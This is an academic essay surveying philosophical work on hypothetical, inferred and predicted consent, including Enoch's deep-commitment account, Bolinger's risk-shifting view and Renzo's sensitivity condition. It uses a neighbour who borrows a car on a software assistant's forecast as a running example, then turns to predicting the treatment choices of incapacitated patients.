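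The political philosopher David Estlund proposes a bolder idea, *normative consent*. Most people think that consent is void if it comes from a threat. Estlund suggests that a refusal can also be void, if it was wrong to refuse. Someone who had a duty to accept an authority is then under it just as if she had consented, even if nobody asked her. Estlund is writing about the authority to give orders, and he accepts that some other wrongful refusals still count. For example, if a woman withdraws from sex only to annoy her partner, she may be behaving badly, but he still has to stop. Manson points out that extending the idea to organ donation would be far more radical than an opt-out scheme, because it drops the assumption that using a dead person's organs without consent is prohibited. Predicting Ana's answer would be little help in applying Estlund's theory, which depends on what she ought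 to agree to, not on what she would say.

### The Transitivity Argument

Enoch's 2017 paper is mostly about what a particular person would agree to. In one example, a man is about to step onto an unstable bridge. You don't share a language and there is no time to find an interpreter, so you hold him back while he protests. It seems to matter that he would agree to this if he knew the bridge was unstable, but two objections seem to show that it can't matter.

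One familiar objection is that a normative power has no effect until someone uses it. If you are thirsty and there is no water, it doesn't help that there would have been water under other conditions.

The other is that hypothetical consent seems to be idle. An unconscious patient would agree to a transfusion because she wants to live, is afraid of dying, and cares about people and projects that she would lose. Those look like good enough reasons to give her the transfusion, so it is unclear what the fact that she would agree adds to them. Enoch calls this the Transitivity Argument. Applied to the patient, it runs as follows:

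1. The transfusion is permissible because she would consent to it.
2. She would consent to it because of her underlying reasons, such as wanting to live.
3. If A holds because of B, and B holds because of C, then A holds because of C.
4. So the transfusion is permissible because of her underlying reasons.
5. So the fact that she would consent plays no part in justifying the transfusion.

Step 2 is hard to deny, because the underlying reasons are defined as whatever would lead her to consent. Someone could deny it by saying that nothing would lead her to consent and that her agreement would be a brute fact. But we ask what she would say if she were conscious, rather than if she were drunk, because we expect a conscious person to respond to the things that matter.

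Step 3 is more open to question, since the meaning of "because" can shift from a cause to a justifying reason. Suppose the patient would agree only out of blind obedience to doctors. Her obedience would cause her to agree, but it doesn't count in favour of a transfusion. Enoch notices this gap but doesn't rely on it, since people would often agree for good reasons.

He replies by accepting the first four steps and rejecting the fifth, and defends this with a comparison from science. Suppose a plant absorbs a substance because the substance dissolves in water. The substance's physical structure explains why it dissolves, and so indirectly explains why the plant absorbs it. But solubility is still the better explanation, because substances with quite different structures can be soluble, and the plant might have absorbed any of them.

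In the same way, the patient might agree because she fears death, loves life, feels a duty to her family or wants to finish a philosophy paper. If the transfusion would be permissible in all these cases, and impermissible if she would not agree, then the fact that she would agree explains why it is permissible. We already think about actual consent this way. Ana's yes releases a stranger whether she gives it because she likes his hat or feels sorry for him.

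This shows only that hypothetical consent could matter, and Enoch says that whether it does must be shown separately for each theory's hypothetical conditions. The condition "if she were conscious" works well because it leaves the patient's reasons open. "If he were rational" may not, since asking what a rational citizen would accept could already amount to asking what there is good reason to accept. Enoch thinks Estlund's theory is especially vulnerable for a similar reason.

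The reply seems to suit predictions made by software. A program that predicts Ana's answers from those of similar users gives no information about why she would agree, but that information is unnecessary if only her answer matters.

The two objections are harder to answer together. Jeremy Waldron distinguished theories that use consent to show something about a person's will from theories that use it to show that the person has certain reasons. Enoch turns this distinction into a dilemma. If hypothetical consent is meant to show that the patient's will favours the transfusion, the objection is that she hasn't willed anything. If it is meant to show that she has reason to accept the transfusion, it is unnecessary, because the reasons are enough on their own. Enoch therefore needs some part of the patient's actual will that exists even when she has made no decision.

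### Five patients

Enoch compares two unconscious patients, one who would agree to a blood transfusion and one who is a Christian Scientist whose religious commitments rule it out. (Jehovah's Witnesses are better known for objecting to blood, and he says their commitment would count in the same way.) Even if survival would be equally good for both patients, there still seems to be a moral difference between treating one and treating the other.

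The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson suggested that if doctors should not treat the believer, it is because surviving by means he rejects would be bad for him. Enoch disagrees, because the believer may admit that survival would be good for him. A religion can forbid an act without treating its result as bad.

He then adds a believer who is awake and two patients who are anxious about needles.

| Patient | Answer | Reason | Enoch's judgement of a transfusion |
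|---|---|---|---|
| Conscious Christian Scientist | Refuses | Religious commitment | Unsure, but worse than treating the conscious anxious patient |
| Conscious anxious patient | Refuses | Fear of needles | Unsure, but possibly permissible |
| Unconscious Christian Scientist | Would refuse | Religious commitment | Unsure, but worse than treating the unconscious anxious patient |
| Unconscious anxious patient | Would refuse | Fear of needles | Permissible, perhaps required |
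| Ordinary unconscious patient | Would agree | Wants to live | Permissible, perhaps required |

Surprisingly, Enoch thinks doctors may treat the unconscious anxious patient even though he would say no if he were awake. Under the German emergency rule, they would first have to decide whether his fear of needles is part of his presumed will.

The anxious patient and the unconscious believer would both refuse, so what they would say can't explain the difference between them. What they would say if they were rational can't explain it either, because the difference remains even if we suppose that a rational version of the patient would lose his fear and a rational version of the believer would lose her faith.

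Enoch thinks the difference between the two cases doesn't depend on the anxious patient waking up grateful and the believer waking up horrified. He thinks it would remain even if the believer turned out to be perfectly happy afterwards. And if both would be upset, it still seems much less serious to hide the transfusion from the anxious patient than from the believer.

Enoch's own explanation is that their commitments differ in *depth*. The believer identifies with her faith, and it is part of how she understands herself. The anxious patient may see his fear as something that happens to him and that he would like to overcome. Enoch makes this more precise with the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's observation that people have desires about their own desires. The believer wants to refuse blood, and she also wants to keep that desire and act on it. The anxious patient wants to avoid the needle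 just as strongly, but he may wish that he didn't, or hope that his love of life will outweigh the fear. Enoch therefore concludes that giving blood to the believer is an "assault on her very self", while giving it to the anxious patient is not.

This also gives Enoch a way out of his dilemma about will and reasons. The believer's commitment remains a fact about her will while she is unconscious, so doctors can respect it without pretending that she has made a decision.

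Enoch doesn't claim that depth always settles whether an act is permissible. A fact can make a moral difference without settling this. Suppose boxing is so harmful that it is wrong to punch someone in the ring even if he agreed to fight. His agreement still makes the punch less wrong. Hypothetical consent might also make an act less wrong without making it permissible.

Enoch says that if the conscious anxious patient passes out, the main problem with giving him the transfusion has been solved, because nobody has to hold him down any more. This is hard to accept, because the patient has already refused. A doctor who heard him say no and then waited for him to faint would seem to be getting round his decision. Enoch's judgement is much more plausible about a patient who arrives unconscious and never had the chance to refuse.

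### The weak-willed believer

If deep commitments explain these cases, perhaps doctors should consider those commitments directly rather than ask what the patient would agree to. That would be a new reason to think hypothetical consent adds nothing.

Enoch answers that the accounts are very close, since having a deep commitment is partly a matter of what one would do under various conditions. He also says the doctor doesn't need to know which commitment it is. A Christian Scientist would refuse because of her doctrine, which the doctor may think is false. The doctor holds back because she would refuse, and because respecting this is a way to respect her autonomy. Enoch adds that he hardly cares which account wins if someone still wants to treat them as rivals.

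His other answer is a case where deep commitment and hypothetical consent conflict. A weak-willed Christian Scientist is as committed as any other, but faced with death he would give in and ask for a transfusion. If he is conscious and does ask, Enoch thinks it is clear that doctors should give it to him. If he is unconscious, his deep commitment counts against the transfusion, but his hypothetical consent counts in favour.

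Enoch admits he isn't sure what to do about the unconscious version. He suggests that this patient differs both from a believer who would have stood firm and from someone with no religious objection, and concludes that commitments and hypothetical consent both count. The argument is fairly weak because it depends on a case he is unsure about. A critic could say that the patient seems different only because we doubt how deep his commitment is.

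The case is still awkward for anyone who relies on predicted agreement. An assistant that knew this man well would correctly predict that he would say yes, even though saying yes would be a failure by his own standards.

### Salt at the dinner table

Enoch argues that whether something hypothetical can replace something actual depends on why we wanted the actual thing. We want water to quench our thirst, which hypothetical water cannot do. But some philosophers say that red things are those that look red, and because a white wall can look red in odd lighting, they switch to how things would look in good lighting. The switch is fair if it still fits their original reason for connecting colours with appearances. So to decide when hypothetical consent will do, we need to know why actual consent matters.

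One reason is autonomy, which Enoch thinks covers two different concerns. He imagines that his daughter, who worries about his health, refuses to pass him the salt even when he insists. He understands the risk, it is his body, and he wants the salt, so her refusal offends against his autonomy. Going without salt would not conflict with his deepest commitments, but he should have the last say over the salt in his dinner. Enoch calls this side of autonomy *sovereignty*. The other side, *non-alienation*, is a matter of living by one's own deep commitments, and the believer loses it if doctors give her blood.

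Enoch (2020) gives clearer definitions in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*. A person has autonomy as non-alienation over some matter to the extent that her own values or deep commitments determine it, and autonomy as sovereignty if she has the last word on it. The two usually go together. But if you hide a weak-willed smoker's cigarettes, you may bring her life closer to her own commitments while taking a decision away from her. Enoch also tries to describe the reverse, with an example he admits is murkier. A woman deeply committed to sexual modesty weakens one evening and invites a man to have sex with her. If he accepts, he may offend against her non-alienation, but certainly not against her sovereignty.

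Hypothetical consent can sometimes satisfy the concern for non-alienation, but it cannot satisfy the concern for sovereignty. If a patient's deep commitments favour the treatment, giving it to her doesn't alienate her from anything, even though she hasn't agreed. But when the father asks for the salt, he makes a decision that is his to make, and it stands even if he would have decided differently after reading about blood pressure.

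Sovereignty also explains what a person can lose when nobody consults her, even if she would have agreed. Dworkin thought his unconscious patient lost nothing. He may be right about someone who can't decide anything at the time, but Ana is able to decide for herself.

The salt example doesn't quite fit Ana's case, because the father has made a decision that his daughter overrides, while Ana hasn't decided anything about the car. Suppose instead that the daughter correctly predicts how much salt her father would want and adds it before he sits down to dinner. She hasn't overridden him, and he might be touched if she did it once. But if she did it every evening, he would no longer be deciding how much salt he ate. Having the last word on something seems to include having the chance to decide it. The neighbour takes that chance away from Ana if he drives off an hour before her meeting ends.

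Enoch mentions an example from Dougherty in which someone gently touches a sleeping train passenger to wake him at the last stop, because he would surely agree. Nobody can ask him first without waking him, which is the purpose of the touch. Enoch suggests that, when so little is at stake, the thought that someone would agree might only be evidence that the act is all right.

Respecting someone's sovereignty can also take a little interpretation. If a composer's score contains an obvious slip, Enoch thinks an editor who corrects it may be respecting her decision and not just her deeper aims. Similarly, if Ana emailed the neighbour that he could have the car on "Tuesday 15th" when the 15th is a Wednesday, her assistant might work out which day she meant. But if the composer insists that the note is right, an editor who changes it can't claim to be respecting her sovereignty.

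The same two concerns help to explain why anyone has the power to consent. According to Enoch, people need it to live autonomous lives. Someone whose consent made no difference to what others may do with the objects around her would not really own anything. He concedes that the explanation doesn't go very deep, because having the last word on a matter is almost the same as having the power to consent. The two still differ, because when Ana lends her car, she makes it permissible for the neighbour to drive it but leaves him to decide whether he does.

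If he is right about this, Ana's consent matters even if, like most people, she has no deep feelings about her car. For an ordinary loan, almost everything her consent protects is sovereignty, which a forecast can't replace.

### Sex and politics

Sex is the clearest example of where sovereignty comes first. Enoch thinks that once a woman has said no, the fact that she would have consented if things had been different can't make sex with her permissible, even if she refused because of a passing desire that she doesn't endorse. But he leaves open whether doctors could go ahead in the case of the conscious anxious patient.

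Both cases involve someone's body, so Enoch has to explain why he treats them differently. He says that not every intrusion on the body matters equally to sovereignty, and that sex seems special. There is also a powerful reason for the transfusion that concerns the patient's own good, and no such reason for sex without consent. And some medical treatment may require only that the patient doesn't object, whereas for sex we may want a positive attitude. This is why unconsciousness can make it easier to justify giving someone a transfusion, but never makes it easier to justify having sex with them.

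Enoch allows that in a long relationship, it may be permissible to wake a partner with a touch that would require actual consent in other settings, because the partner would have consented if awake. Keiser's example of Mona and Lisa is similar. Enoch adds that even if hypothetical consent can never make sex permissible, it might affect how seriously wrong the act is. Non-alienation also matters, which may be one reason people often think a superficial yes isn't enough.

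Enoch tests his view of sex by imagining an *ideal advisor*, an improved version of a person, who advises on what should happen to the actual person. We should ask what the advisor would want for her given that she has not consented. The advisor would very plausibly oppose the sex, because some of our deepest commitments about sexual contact are to having the final say. So someone who ignores a person's sovereignty over sex may also violate one of her deep commitments.

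Enoch finds the political case nearly as clear. He thinks a ruler who gave nobody a vote would still be a dictator, even if his rule fitted everyone's deep commitments. Enoch concludes that hypothetical consent can't explain legitimate political authority, though he concedes that fitting everyone's commitments would count in favour of a political arrangement. This brings him closer to Stark than his conclusion suggests, since she never thought that hypothetical agreement allows a state to coerce anyone.

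### The colleague's book

A person can care about having the final say over much smaller things. In an unpublished paper that Enoch discusses, Japa Pallikkathayil describes an absent colleague who has a book you want to borrow. He would gladly lend it if you asked, but he would resent your taking it without asking.

In this example, "he would agree if I asked" is true, but it is a bad reason for taking the book. The colleague cares about being asked. When we imagine him agreeing, we imagine that somebody has asked him, but nobody has asked him when you take the book from his shelf. His willingness to lend it on request is therefore little evidence that he is willing to have you take it without asking.

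Enoch suggests that appealing to an ideal advisor might deal with such cases. We would ask what the colleague's ideal advisor would recommend, rather than what the colleague would say to a request. The advisor would know that nobody has asked and that the choice is between taking the book now and leaving it, and would presumably say to leave it. This seems right, but the advisor's recommendation is much harder to predict than the colleague's answer, because there are no past recommendations from ideal advisors to base a prediction on.

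Enoch also describes a patient with the opposite problem. She deeply wants a transfusion because she wants to live, but she would never consent to one, because she believes her religion forbids consenting to a transfusion but not receiving one. An accurate prediction of her answer would be a refusal, even though she might be relieved if the doctors went ahead without asking. Enoch doesn't know what the doctors should do, and he proposes to set such cases aside and consider only people whose reasons concern the act itself rather than consenting to it.

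That restriction is reasonable in a philosophy paper, but an assistant can't easily adopt it, because plenty of people care about being asked. Suppose Ana and Bea have identical histories of requests and answers, but Ana doesn't mind when people borrow her things without asking, and Bea hates it. An assistant that learned only from their answers would predict the same answers for both, and it could be right every time. More answers wouldn't help, because each would still be a response to being asked. To tell the two women apart, the assistant would need other evidence, such as how each reacted when she found that someone had used her bicycle without asking.

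An assistant of this kind would also treat Enoch's two unconscious refusers alike. It would predict a no from both the believer and the patient who is afraid of needles, although Enoch thinks that doctors may treat the one who is afraid. The reasons behind an answer matter to the extent that they show whether it comes from something the person endorses, even though the reply to the Transitivity Argument made them seem irrelevant. Software would therefore also have to predict whether the person endorses what lies behind the answer, and people may not want it to do that. Enoch says that we might not want the state to diagnose its citizens' deep commitments.

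Suppose, though, that Ana's assistant had the right evidence and correctly predicted that she wouldn't mind the neighbour taking the car without asking. The neighbour would then have an answer to Pallikkathayil's example, and taking the car wouldn't go against Ana's deep commitments. If Enoch is right that hypothetical consent can make an act less wrong without making it permissible, the neighbour might wrong her only slightly. But Ana has the right to decide whether to lend the car, and she could tell him in an hour whether he may take it.

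## 2019 to 2022: acting on an inference about someone's decision

The neighbour would rather not wait an hour. He could point out that people rely on guesses about consent all the time, since even when Ana says yes, he can't see whether she means it. In *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent*, Bolinger (2019) uses this kind of uncertainty to argue for a claim about what consent is.

### Who carries the risk of a mistake

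Bolinger imagines a world without consent, where surgery wrongs nobody as long as the patient stably and autonomously wants it. Arnold asks Beth to perform an operation that he doesn't strictly need but that would probably improve his life. Beth would like to help, but people often misjudge what they want, and Arnold might not even be sincere. If he didn't want the operation, she will have seriously wronged him and will owe him compensation, however careful she was. She wrongs nobody by declining, so she may well decline, and Arnold would lose the likely benefit.

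Better evidence about what Arnold wants would make Beth less likely to wrong him, but she would still be responsible if she did. His consent shifts the risk of a mistake to him. Once he has consented, she doesn't wrong him by operating, even if he was mistaken about what he wanted.

A forecast can't shift the risk in this way. If Ana tells the neighbour he can have the car but secretly minds, she is to blame for the misunderstanding. If he takes it because her assistant predicted she would agree, and she minds, he is the one who made the mistake.

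Bolinger thinks the risk comes back if consent requires a particular state of mind. Beth can't see into Arnold's head, so his signature would only be evidence that he had given her permission. Bolinger calls this problem *normative opacity*. Her solution is that communicating consent is enough, even if the person doesn't inwardly agree. For example, someone tells her flatmate that he can borrow her car for the weekend and where to find the key. If he borrows it, she can't complain that he did so without her consent, even if she spoke thoughtlessly and didn't mean to give permission. Bolinger leaves open whether a private decision could also be enough.

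Defenders of the mental-state view can reply that Beth has a complete excuse if she relies on a signed form. Bolinger answers that a conscientious surgeon wants to avoid wronging her patients, not just to avoid blame. When Beth is deciding whether to operate, having permission counts in favour of going ahead, but the prospect of being excused later doesn't. This is a good reply, but Bolinger's account removes only some of the opacity, because Beth also can't tell whether Arnold's brother threatened him into signing, and Bolinger mostly sets such defects aside.

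Bolinger's account lets people consent by accident, so she limits which behaviour can count as consent. People in the community must generally know that the behaviour communicates consent, and they must be able to avoid it without undue burden. Anyone relying on the behaviour must also look for a clearer sign if a mistake would be serious and would mostly hurt the person they think has consented. Flirting is weak evidence that someone is willing to have sex, but nobody may rely on it when they could easily ask.

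A forecast from Ana's past behaviour doesn't meet these conditions. When she lends someone a ladder, it becomes more likely that she would also lend her car, but nobody in her street thinks that lending a ladder communicates permission to drive the car. Even if the street adopted that convention, she could avoid giving permission only by refusing to lend ladders, and she enjoys lending them. It seems unreasonable to make her give that up to keep control of her car.

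Bolinger also describes what happens when someone acts on good but misleading evidence. A nurse hands a doctor a consent form and says he saw the patient sign it, but he is mistaken. The patient didn't sign it and doesn't want the surgery. If the doctor operates, she is blameless, but she still wrongs the patient and owes him compensation. Bolinger compares such mistakes to losing a rational bet, which the bettor still has to pay. The neighbour has less of an excuse than this doctor, because he knows that Ana hasn't answered.

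### The porch

The evidence so far has been about what someone wants or would say, but people can sometimes infer that someone has already made a decision. Gerver (2020), in *Inferring Consent Without Communication*, argues that such an inference can be enough for consent. She agrees with some defenders of the communicative view that consent requires common knowledge of the permission, but thinks people can sometimes gain that knowledge by inference from facts about the world, without communicating.

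In her main example, which Renzo quotes, a hurricane is about to destroy the porch of Katya's neighbour, who is abroad. Katya can save it with reinforcements, but only by entering his property. He has heard about the hurricane but can't contact her. Katya knows people care a great deal about their porches, so she infers that he has decided to waive his right to keep her out, or at least that he would like to waive it. She also infers that he can work out that she has inferred this, because he follows the news and knows she understands how people feel about their porches.

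It matters which of the two things Katya infers, because an owner who would merely like to waive his right hasn't yet done so. Since nobody can know something false, she has the knowledge that Gerver requires only if the owner has given permission. Even if her inference is perfectly reasonable, she may not have his consent. He might, for example, have heard the news and thought only about his roof.

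The owner knows about the hurricane, so he has had a chance to make up his mind, whereas Ana usually has no idea that anyone needs her car. Her case comes closest to his if she and her neighbour wave to each other on the morning the truck tows his car away. The neighbour then knows that she knows he is stranded, and both know that she is generous with her things, so he could reason much as Katya does. If Ana did decide to lend him the car, this may be his best argument for taking the keys without hearing from her. But she may have felt sorry for him and gone back to worrying about her meeting without deciding anything about the car.

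### Two devices

Renzo agrees with Gerver that consent doesn't require communication, but he thinks Katya's inference is the wrong way to find out whether someone has consented. He imagines two devices to explain why.

One device detects people's desires, such as to nap, eat pizza or be kissed. He thinks that even if it never failed, it would be of little help with consent, because people don't always permit what they want.

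The other device lights up when someone decides to waive a claim. Renzo stipulates that everyone is connected to it, willingly or not, so nobody communicates anything by being connected. The light is a sign of the decision, as sweat is a sign that someone is hot. If it came on when Ana decided to lend her car, Renzo sees no reason why the neighbour should also have to wait for her to say so.

Defenders of the communicative view could object that people often want to choose when to announce a decision. Ana might decide at noon to lend the car and look forward to surprising the neighbour with the news at one. Renzo thinks people value control over whether an act wrongs them, and that who reports a decision matters only because people are usually the best source on their own decisions. Ana could be annoyed that the device spoiled her surprise and still not think the neighbour had taken her car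 without permission.

A forecast from past behaviour is more like the desire detector. Both pick up things that tend to lead to a decision, and the forecast isn't based on how Ana feels today. Suppose her history and desires stay the same, but she decides on a whim to keep the car at home. The desire detector still shows that she would like to help and the assistant still predicts a yes, but the decision detector doesn't light up.

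Renzo calls the missing property *sensitivity*. The neighbour's conduct is sensitive to Ana's decision if he would have acted differently had she decided differently. Katya's conduct isn't sensitive to the owner's decision, because she would have reasoned the same way and gone in even if he had decided on a whim that nobody was to set foot on his land. Renzo therefore holds that full consent involves three things: the person has decided, there is some sign of the decision, and the other person responds to that sign.

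When someone has decided but the other person isn't tracking the decision, Renzo calls the consent defective, as with the father who silently let his son take the money. He finds the same pattern in other normative powers. In one example, soldiers enraged by the sight of the enemy are about to charge without orders, and their general hurriedly orders the attack to save face. Renzo thinks the order is binding, so a soldier who stayed behind would be disobeying it. But something has still gone wrong, because orders are supposed to guide what soldiers do, and this general has fitted his order to what they were going to do anyway. Similarly, a person can forgive someone who never apologised, but the offender still ought to apologise.

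If the owner of the porch really had decided to let Katya in, then on this account he has no complaint against her, but she may still owe him something, perhaps just a note explaining the footprints in the flower bed. If he hadn't decided anything, he hasn't given even defective consent. Renzo still thinks Katya should save the porch. He denies that relying on reasonable expectations about what someone would authorise is consent, but allows that it may be permissible when the person has no way of giving consent.

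Likewise, if Ana privately decided this morning to lend the car, and the neighbour took it because of a forecast based on her history, she has no claim against him, but he ought to tell her what he did and perhaps apologise.

### Twenty refusals

If the forecasts are good, it may be unclear why sensitivity matters. An accurate assistant will mostly match Ana's decisions, perhaps more often than the neighbour would by asking her.

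Suppose that Ana receives 1,000 requests to borrow her car over the years. She would grant 980 and refuse 20, and the refusals follow no pattern. An assistant that has only her history can't tell which requests she will refuse, so its best policy is to predict yes every time. The alternative is for the neighbour to ask her over a bad phone line, on which he or she mishears 3% of Ana's answers, whether yes or no.

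| | Always predict yes | Ask Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Correct about her answer | 980 (98%) | 970 (97%) |
| Refusals he recognises, out of 20 | 0 | About 19 |
| Times he takes the car against her answer | 20 | About 1 |
| Times he leaves the car although she would lend it | 0 | About 29 |

The assistant is more accurate, but it misses every refusal. It would make the same predictions about a woman who granted all 1,000 requests, so Ana's decision on a particular day doesn't affect whether the neighbour drives off.

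Caring only about accuracy has an even odder result. The neighbour hears a no about 49 times, but Ana actually said yes about 29 of those times. Whenever he hears a no, he has probably misheard, so if he only wanted to be right as often as possible, he would take the car anyway. But he could ask again. If the line distorts each answer independently, then when he hears no twice in a row, she has really refused about 96% of the time.

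Renzo explains what is wrong with ignoring Ana's answers by drawing on Philip Pettit's distinction between respecting a value and promoting it. Someone who wanted to promote honesty might tell one lie to prevent five others, whereas someone who respected honesty would not tell the lie. Renzo thinks autonomy is mainly a value to respect. Leaving aside justified paternalism, it is wrong to disregard a decision someone has made, even if doing so is part of a method that would fit her decisions better in the long run. The 980 loans Ana was happy to make therefore don't justify the neighbour in disregarding her refusal of the other 20.

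He takes the idea of sensitivity from epistemology, the study of knowledge. Philosophers including Enoch have used it to explain why courts shouldn't punish people on statistical evidence alone. Nathaniel Sharadin has raised a related worry about predicting what patients would choose.

A critic could explain the example of the 1,000 requests without appealing to sensitivity. Taking Ana's car against her will seems worse than leaving it in the drive when she would have been glad to lend it. If it is more than about one and a half times as bad, simply adding up the harms shows that asking is better. So a person who wanted to promote Ana's autonomy could also reject the assistant. To show that sensitivity matters in itself, we need an example in which the assistant is good at spotting refusals.

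### Better assistants

The assistant could start using live data, reading Ana's messages and calendar and learning from her watch that she slept badly. When her mother rings at three to ask for a lift to the hospital, the assistant changes its forecast from yes to no. The neighbour's conduct now depends on what is happening to Ana today, and some of those 20 refusals may turn out to have causes that couldn't be seen in her history.

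Most of this information is about things that might influence Ana's decision. If she decided to refuse despite being well rested and free that day, the forecast would still be yes. But some of the information could come from the decision itself. She might draft the message "Sorry, I need the car today" and get called back into her meeting before sending it. An assistant that responds to the draft is doing more than forecasting her decision, and works like Renzo's second device, although less reliably. Because the same assistant could do both jobs in one afternoon, it would have to tell the neighbour whether it had found a decision or only reasons to expect one.

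An ordinary yes isn't perfectly sensitive either. If Ana says yes at noon and silently changes her mind at half past twelve, the neighbour will still take the car at one. However, she can correct him by sending a message. She can't correct a forecast just by deciding, and she may not even know the assistant has made one.

Now suppose an assistant makes one mistake in a million and predicts refusals as accurately as agreement. A neighbour who relied on it would take the car against Ana's answer much less often than one who asked her over the bad line, so weighing the downsides of each method now favours the forecast.

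It is also less obvious that the neighbour's conduct is insensitive to Ana's decision. If she had been going to refuse, the assistant would almost certainly have predicted it. Whether this counts depends on how we imagine her deciding differently. The assistant's noon forecast stays the same if we change only her decision at one o'clock, but it changes if we also change whatever led her to that decision. Renzo wants Ana's decision to guide the neighbour, which favours keeping the past fixed, because a decision at one o'clock can't guide anyone at noon. But then his argument requires the decision itself to make the difference to the neighbour's conduct, and it isn't enough that the conduct would match what she decided.

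In *Proper address and epistemic conditions for acting on sexual consent*, Steglich-Petersen and Munch give another reason to doubt that reliability is what's missing. They discuss a case from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey in which Sally tells some friends that she consents to having sex with Sam that evening. The friends are trustworthy and pass this on, so Sam comes to know it. Lackey thinks he still isn't permitted to act as if Sally had consented, because he needs to hear it from her. Only Sally can waive her right, and she normally knows best whether she has.

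Steglich-Petersen and Munch agree that Sam may not go ahead, but they think the reason is that Sally hasn't yet consented, because she spoke to her friends and never addressed Sam. To argue that evidence isn't the problem, they imagine Lisa, an expert in body language who can tell real consent from merely apparent consent better than the person receiving it can. Someone who cared only about reliability should prefer Lisa's word to his partner's. If he still needs to hear from his partner, the reason can't be that she is more reliable.

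This is a difficult case for Renzo. Sally seems to have decided, and Sam is responding to a sign of her decision, her friends' report. On Renzo's account, that looks like full consent. He could answer that Sally has only told her friends what she intends to agree to in the evening, and hasn't waived anything yet. This is plausible, because most people who discuss such plans with friends still expect to decide when the time comes. If so, even a perfectly reliable report of her plans would not be a report of consent.

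The near-perfect assistant has the same limitation when nobody has asked Ana anything. There is no decision for the neighbour to respond to, and Enoch's point about the last say still applies. The assistant could be useful if the neighbour also asked Ana. If he heard a yes over the bad line but the assistant predicted a no, he would have good reason to ring her back.

### A hand on the shoulder

Small everyday touches are awkward for any view on which people must track each other's decisions. Suppose Ana gets bad news at work, and a friend puts a hand on her shoulder. He didn't ask, and she hadn't decided to allow it, but he expected her not to mind. If an expectation can't replace a decision, he seems to have wronged her.

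Defenders of the communicative view already make some allowance for cases like this. Dougherty insists on communication only when the stakes are high. Bolinger thinks people can communicate consent more casually when mistakes do little harm and are easy to correct. Both still look for some behaviour from Ana, who may have done nothing but stare at her screen.

Räty has a simpler explanation. She observes that casual touch, such as a hand on the shoulder, is typically permitted between friends and close acquaintances but not between strangers, and that such permissions partly define the kind of relationship people have. On this view, Ana's friend doesn't need to infer that she has decided anything, because he already has permission as her friend.

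Suppose a stranger on a train wears glasses that predict how people will react to being touched, and the glasses show with 99% confidence that Ana would not mind his hand on her shoulder. Her friend might be only 90% sure. Most people would still object to the stranger touching her and not to the friend doing so, which suggests that the friendship matters here and not the forecast.

Sensitivity matters between friends too. If Ana stiffens or moves away, her friend has to take his hand off, even if she has never minded before. Renzo thinks people who are close can often read each other well enough to recognise a decision before anyone speaks. Ana's friend does this when he watches how she reacts now, but not when he relies on how she reacted last month.

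Neighbours can have similar understandings about ladders, and perhaps about cars. If Ana and her neighbour have gone in and out of each other's sheds for ten years, he may already be allowed to take the ladder without asking, and her assistant could remind him of this if he forgets. But he and Ana developed that understanding together, and the assistant can't create one about the car by predicting that she would be happy for him to take it.

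### Approval in the evening

The neighbour might rely on how Ana will feel tonight instead of trying to show that she has decided anything. Suppose the assistant predicts, with 99% confidence, that she will be glad he took the car. Renzo denies that people can consent to past conduct, partly because nobody could try to respect a decision that comes after the act. A good forecast seems to help with this problem, because if the neighbour can tell at one o'clock how Ana will feel at seven, he can try to do only what she will approve of.

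But her approval would still come too late. Renzo thinks consent should guide what other people do, and by seven Ana can only respond to what the neighbour has already done. The neighbour can also influence her response. Perhaps there is a 90% chance she would approve if he just brought the car back, and a 99% chance if he also filled the tank and left flowers on the seat. But it would be strange if buying flowers gave him more of a right to take the car at one.

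Bolinger would also rule this out. She compares consent to public law, because a person who consents sets rules for how others may treat her. Following the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, she thinks such rules should be *prospective*, meaning they apply to what people do afterwards.

Renzo acknowledges that some philosophers, including Chwang, think consent after the act can be valuable. If they are right, he says, he has misplaced the boundaries of valid consent, but the rest of his account would survive. Even then, a prediction of Ana's approval would not be her consent. On Chwang's view, what counts is whether she actually ends up not minding. If she comes home and does mind, the neighbour can't answer her by showing that there was only a 1% chance that she would.

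The neighbour might instead expect Ana to forgive him. Renzo separates consent from forgiving someone in advance, which gives up a complaint against that person but leaves their duty in place. If Ana forgives everyone, an assistant could predict with near certainty that she will forgive the neighbour by the evening, but he would still have had a duty to leave her car alone that afternoon.

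## To 2026: predicting what patients would choose

Unlike Ana, who can answer the neighbour as soon as her meeting ends, many hospital patients are unconscious or have severe dementia and can't make decisions about their treatment, so someone else has to. Researchers have been trying for about two decades to better predict what these patients would choose. Their situation is probably the strongest case for acting on a prediction of someone's decision.

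### Relatives' guesses

*Substituted judgment* means deciding for an incapacitated person as that person would have decided. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates the factual question of what the patient would decide in the present circumstances if she were able to from the moral claim that others should decide the same way for her. More accurate predictions help answer the factual question, but they don't support the moral claim.

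Suppose Ana is in a coma after an accident and her kidneys are failing. If she left an *advance directive*, a document recording which treatments she would want, her doctors can follow it. But many people never write one, and no directive covers every situation. Most US states then tell doctors to turn to a surrogate, typically the next of kin. If that is Ana's sister, she would have to work out whether Ana would want dialysis, even if she herself would choose something else for Ana.

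Relatives often guess wrongly what a patient would choose, although they know the patient well. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, summarise their 2006 systematic review of 16 studies. Researchers asked patients what they would want if they could not decide for themselves, and separately asked each patient's surrogate to predict the answers. In one scenario, patients imagined that they had been in a coma for months after a stroke and were unlikely to wake, and said whether doctors should try to revive them if their heart stopped. Across 151 scenarios, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates gave 19,526 pairs of answers. The surrogates were right about 68% of the time.

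*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* seems too harsh in claiming that surrogates do no better than chance, since a coin toss would be right about half the time on yes-or-no questions. Still, the surrogates got nearly a third of the answers wrong, and more than 90% of the scenarios concerned treatment that the patient needed to stay alive.

Surrogates chosen by patients predicted the patients' wishes no more accurately than surrogates assigned by law, and discussing those wishes did not improve accuracy. Several studies found that doctors were even less accurate. But the evidence on discussion may have changed. Starke and Jox (2024), in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, cite later research and say that thorough advance care planning does make substituted judgment more accurate.

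### Predicting from other people's answers

Shalowitz and colleagues compared surrogates with a simple rule based on opinion polls and other surveys. These surveys suggested that many Americans want life-saving treatment if it gives them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, but not if it would leave them permanently unable to do so. The rule predicted that everyone would choose this way. When a scenario gave no odds, the researchers went by whether it described the outlook positively or negatively. In the same scenarios, the rule was right in 78.5% of cases and surrogates in 78.4%. The researchers suspected that surrogates scored higher than 68% here because these scenarios were easier.

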